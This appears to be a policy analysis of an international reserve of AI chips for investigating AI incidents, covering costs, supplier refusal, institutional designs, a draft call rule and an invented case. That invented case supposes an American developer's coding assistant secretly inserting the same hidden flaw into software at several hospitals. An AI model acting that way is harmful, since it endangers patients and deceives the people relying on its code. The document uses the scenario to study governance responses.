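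Chips also age quickly. Newer generations overtake them within years or even months, according to Belfield. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their financial model that data centres replace chips every four years, so an institution that wanted to keep 10,000 fairly modern chips would have to buy about 2,500 a year. Even then, it could fall behind the largest AI companies. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that hardware for the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Over that period, a $300 million cluster would fall from 10 per cent of the leading cluster's hardware cost to about 1.5 per cent. The projection is rough, and old chips can still run many tests, but a reserve for work on the newest models would need constant spending.

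Very few governments and companies have much compute to promise, so an institution could recruit a hundred governments and gain almost no chips. In October 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google has roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and report that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI cluster in operation.

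Compute can be delivered very fast because investigators can use a distant machine over a network, but the owner can end that access just as fast. A government withdrawing a battalion has to bring its soldiers home in public view, while a company can withdraw compute by closing an account. Abecassis et al. and Phillips-Robins et al. both warn that users of foreign machines could lose access during a crisis.

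Future chips might tighten such control. Belfield describes designs in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a digitally signed permission, and others in which a large job starts only after several parties have approved it. If an international institution were one of those parties, it could block a job it considered dangerous. But it could not make a chip's owner run a job the institution wanted, so the technology would help much more with a ban than with a reserve.

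Data centres are also fixed targets. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. A reserve would therefore need machines in more than one region.

One clear advantage of compute is that an institution can measure delivery precisely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours used and the network connections in order to bill their customers. An institution with a cloud contract could calculate its delivery rate hour by hour. But these records do not cover machines that owners run for themselves, and a dishonest supplier might alter the records. Counters built into the chips would be harder to falsify, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

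Finally, investigators of an AI incident would need the model, as well as the staff and data that some Covid-19 projects lacked. The model may be the hardest of these to get, because a developer that sends its weights to an outside data centre risks having them stolen. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached what the research organisation RAND defines as the third of five security levels, the level needed to stop ordinary criminal gangs. A developer would have some reason to doubt that a new international body could do better.

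### What 10,000 chips would cost

A year has 8,760 hours, so 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. In May 2026, the lowest advertised price for renting a GB200, an advanced Nvidia chip, without a long contract was $10.50 an hour, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that price, renting 10,000 of them for a year would cost about $920 million.

The institution could recover some of this cost by renting them out as pre-emptible capacity, which is compute that users get at a discount because they can lose it at short notice. If users paid 40 per cent less than the normal price and took every hour, they would pay $552 million and the institution would pay the other $368 million. The discount is only an illustration, and some hours would probably go unsold.

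| Arrangement | Cost to the institution |
|---|---:|
| Rent 10,000 chips for a year and leave them idle | $920 million |
| The same, with users taking 70 per cent of the hours at a 40 per cent discount | $534 million |
| The same, with users taking every hour at a 40 per cent discount | $368 million |
| Hold no reserve and rent 10,000 chips for two weeks | $35 million |

A large buyer could pay less than these sums. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that customers who commit for several years get lower prices, and that rents fall as newer chips appear. Older chips would be cheaper still. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Buying 10,000 would therefore have cost roughly $313 million, or $78 million a year over four years, not counting buildings, electricity and staff.

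The last row of the table weakens the case for a reserve the most. If an institution needed the chips for two weeks a year and paid ten times the normal price, it would spend $353 million, still slightly less than the cheapest year-round arrangement. A reserve of new chips therefore makes sense mainly if the institution might be unable to get them in time at any reasonable price.

### The argument for a reserve

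The case for a reserve depends on four premises:

1. An international body will sometimes need thousands of chips within days.
2. It will not be able to meet that need by renting chips or asking for them.
3. Those who promised chips in advance will deliver them.
4. Holding the reserve will cost less than going without it.

Investigating a rare model failure could plausibly create a large, sudden need for compute. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, each run takes one chip an hour, and investigators want to observe ten failures. They would need about a million chip-hours, which would take just over four days with 10,000 chips and more than a year with 100. The example doesn't show how often such a need would arise, and no international body is known to have had an emergency that required more than a few hundred chips. A sceptic could argue that investigators mostly need records,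 a copy of the model and people who understand it, and that a few hundred chips may be enough to repeat what happened.

The rental market is a serious challenge to the second premise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre's chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, which would leave 30 per cent of its capacity spare. Owners also lent machines quickly when asked to help with Covid-19 research in 2020. An institution could keep money in a fund, agree terms with several cloud companies in advance and rent chips only when it needed them.

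Supporters of a reserve can answer that spare capacity is often in the wrong place or available only at night, while investigators may need thousands of closely connected chips for days. Supply also cannot grow quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes about two years from approval to first operation. An attack that disabled several data centres would leave all their customers looking for replacement capacity at once. The case for a reserve is therefore fairly weak for an ordinary incident and much stronger for one that disrupts the market itself.

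Under the delivery rule, suppliers would keep their promises if B + P > C. Governments have often withheld promised resources that they needed themselves, and OpenAI's own safety team reportedly failed to get the chips it expected. But the lost rent need not be large. Two weeks of 10,000 chips is worth about $35 million, whereas Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

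A company might also refuse to provide promised compute because it fears losing ground to a rival or suspects that investigators would find fault with its own product. An institution can reduce these risks by using suppliers with no stake in the incident and by penalizing refusal. It can also set up accounts and software in advance, so that the chips become available unless the supplier actively blocks access. These measures would not bind the government of the country where the chips are located.

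The premise about cost is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how likely or how damaging the relevant incidents are. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an incident in which the reserve makes a difference, a reserve costing $368 million a year must prevent an average of about $7.4 billion in damage per incident to justify its cost. If the chance is 1 per cent, it must prevent about $37 billion. Opponents can add that the same money would pay for many inspectors and safety researchers, who might prevent the incident.

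A failure in widely used AI systems could easily cost tens of billions of dollars, but a reserve would only help investigators understand the failure sooner, and much of the damage might already have happened. A reserve should also be compared with a fund that rents chips when necessary, since an institution without a reserve could still do that. Until there is better evidence about the need, a trial reserve of 2,000 chips, at about $74 million a year, would be easier to defend than one of 10,000.

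### Four forms and how a supplier could refuse

| Form | Who holds the chips | Who makes the call | Who pays | How the institution could be refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby list of national clusters | Governments and public computing centres | Each government, after a request | The owner | The government declines, or its own researchers keep the machine |
| Contracts for first call on pre-emptible capacity | Cloud companies | The institution | The institution, from members' money | The company pays damages instead, or its government forbids delivery |
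| Assessed share of national compute | Mostly private companies, under national law | The institution, under its voting rules | Each member state | The state undercounts its chips or never makes companies provide them |
| Cluster that the institution owns | The institution | The institution | Members, in advance | The host cuts off power or access, or a supplier withholds chips or models |

A standby list would be the easiest form to create. Governments would register public supercomputers, and the institution would check the machines and practise using them. The list would cost little and could work well for research that many governments want to support. But a government could still refuse a request, as with any standby pledge, and it would have a defensible reason, because its own scientists would already be using the machine.

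Under a first-call contract, the institution would pay a cloud company a retainer all year. The company would rent the chips to ordinary customers at a discount and take the chips back when the institution called for them. The retainer could equal the discount, which is $4.20 per chip-hour in the example above. During a call, the institution would also pay the $6.30 that the ordinary customer would have paid.

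A company could still find it cheaper to break the contract than to lose an important customer, or it could delay delivery with a long security review. The company's government is the greater risk. According to Belfield, the US Defense Production Act works mainly by requiring companies to complete government orders before any others. If the government used it for cloud computing, an American company could lawfully make the institution wait until government orders were filled, much as India's export halt overrode COVAX's vaccine contracts. Ansari notes that the United States has also proposed limiting cloud access for foreign users who would not be allowed to buy the chips themselves.

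An assessed share would work like UN dues, except that members would owe computing time. If each state owed 1 per cent of the compute on its territory, the United States would owe the equivalent of 10,790 H100s, China 2,310 and the rest of the G7 790, based on the October 2025 figures. If the United States refused, the institution would lose 78 per cent of the total from these countries, whereas the American share of the UN's regular budget is 22 per cent.

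Most of these chips also belong to companies. A government would have to buy computing time from them or force them to provide it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, which requires compensation. A state could therefore avoid delivering by signing the agreement and then failing to pass the necessary law or approve the money, or by disputing which chips count.

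An institution that owned its cluster would not have to remove other customers or persuade a company to cooperate. Its staff could use the cluster every day and would know how it worked. But it would take years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that most of the countries they studied need two to three years to bring a large data centre into operation. Belfield also expects that by the time governments agree on a joint project, buyers will have already ordered the current generation of chips. He suggests that governments commit in advance to buying the next generation.

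Even then, the host government could block the network connection or stop staff from entering. It would have more reason to do so than the host of a uranium bank, because almost any country with a modern data centre would have its own uses for the chips. The government of the country where the chips are designed could refuse to license replacements. An owned cluster could be useful for drills and sensitive work that companies should not see, but contracts with several companies in different countries would probably provide more chips for the same money.

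### What existing proposals would pool

Several recent proposals would place large amounts of compute under a joint arrangement. Depending on the proposal, the main aim is to build advanced AI, to keep control of it among allies, or to prevent it. None is meant as an emergency reserve, but they show how much control governments might be willing to share.

| Proposal | Who would take part | Where the chips would be | Who would decide |
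|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States, democratic allies and leading companies | Jointly funded clusters in the United States | The US government, after consulting the others |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized "bridge powers", without the United States or China | A few core sites, plus members' own machines | Appointed managers, under the members' oversight |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | The United States and other democracies | Data centres across the member countries, mostly private | Each government, with no formal joint body |
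| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China at first, then as many states as possible | Declared and monitored sites, which companies could still own | A council on which the United States and China each have a veto |

Belfield's project comes closest to a jointly funded cluster, but the United States would host it, use it most and make the final decisions. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' access depended on their contributions. Allies could complain or withdraw, but withdrawing would not give them back a cluster on American soil. Belfield ranks the allied project above purely private or national ones on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

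Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid such dependence. Under their plan, members would contribute money, machines, data or staff, and could receive access in proportion to their contributions. The partnership might begin by renting foreign compute, but should rent as little as possible. Its chips would still come largely from American companies. A reserve would also take up a large part of the partnership's capacity. In October 2025, 10,000 H100s would have been an eighth of the combined capacity of the G7 countries other than the United States.

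Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose network with no shared pool. They expect responses to AI crises to come from "those with the ability and the will to act", which amounts to lending case by case. They also argue that a country or bloc could gain influence by hosting compute, much as oil exporters do, and that even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply would be enough if the host could credibly threaten to shut it down. A host that accepted this reasoning would be reluctant to give up its right to refuse an international request for compute.

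Scher and colleagues go furthest in controlling compute, proposing a treaty that would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared site, open to inspection. Companies could keep their large data centres, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a large data centre and use them remotely. The treaty would control what people do with chips without deciding who gets to use them. An inspector could refuse to approve a training run, but could not order the company to use its chips for an investigation instead.

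The treaty would still remove some obstacles to a reserve. Governments would update a register of their clusters at least every 90 days, so an assessed share would be much easier to calculate. Each cluster might also have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it. However, Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty.

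### A draft rule for calling the reserve

A reserve could be well suited to a rule like the one in the draft treaty that would let the head of its technical body tighten certain limits immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The oil-sharing treaty similarly lets emergency measures begin unless members vote to stop them. A rule for a reserve of 10,000 chips, held under first-call contracts, could likewise let emergency use begin without prior approval.

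| Element | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A member government or a developer reports that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm in at least two countries. The institution's director confirms that investigators need more chips than they have |
| Vote | The call takes effect at once. Members can cancel it within 24 hours by a two-thirds vote. A majority must approve any extension beyond 30 days |
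| Delivery | Suppliers provide half the chips within 24 hours and all of them within 72 hours, connected and ready to use |
| Drills | The institution calls 5 per cent of the chips twice a year, once without warning, and publishes the results |
| Penalty | A company that fails to deliver repays a year's retainer. A government that blocks delivery loses its vote on calls and its access to the reserve for two years |

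The rule favours acting early because a false alarm is fairly cheap. Calling all 10,000 chips for ten days would add about $15 million to the retainers. Some ordinary customers would lose access to their machines, but they would have accepted that risk in return for the discount.

The penalty for companies is also large compared with what they could gain by refusing. A company with 2,000 chips could earn about $5 million by renting them to someone else for ten days at full price, but it would have to repay almost $74 million. The rent alone would not be reason enough to refuse, though a company might still do so in order to protect its reputation or its largest customer.

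The voting rule would be much harder to negotiate because it gives nobody a veto. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would insist on one, and Belfield expects the United States to keep the final decision in any project it leads. But if both countries had vetoes, the institution might be unable to investigate an incident involving an American or Chinese developer, and most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

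### The rule in an invented incident

Suppose 30 governments have joined, and five companies each hold 2,000 chips for the reserve. Two of the companies are in the United States, and the others are in Canada, Finland and Japan. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, two governments report that an American developer's coding assistant has put the same hidden flaw into software at several hospitals. At 3 p.m., the director calls all 10,000 chips for ten days. Six governments vote to cancel the call, but cancelling requires 20 votes, so the call stands.

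By 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the Canadian, Finnish and Japanese companies have provided 6,000 chips, more than the 5,000 due. One of the American companies completes its security checks and delivers its 2,000 chips at 3 a.m. on Thursday, 12 hours before the final deadline. The US government orders the other American company to serve a federal agency first, so it delivers nothing. The delivery rate at the deadline is 80 per cent.

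The investigators get much less than this figure suggests. The developer fears that someone will steal its model, so it withholds the weights until 3 p.m. on Wednesday and then allows them only in the American and Canadian data centres. The 4,000 chips in Finland and Japan are available but cannot run the model. Over the ten days, the investigators can use 744,000 of the 2.4 million chip-hours they called, or 31 per cent.

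The penalties do not help much either. The American company that delivered nothing can argue that it had to obey its government, and a court might well excuse it. The US government loses its vote and its access to the reserve for two years, but it has more computing power at home than the reserve could offer, so the threat was unlikely to change its decision.

The institution could contract for 12,500 chips, 2,500 from each company, so that it would still have 10,000 if any one company failed to deliver. This would raise its annual retainers from $368 million to $460 million. It could also require developers to agree beforehand which data centres may hold their models' weights, and test transferring the weights in its drills. But American developers would probably choose American data centres, which would put more of the usable reserve under the control of the government that blocked delivery.
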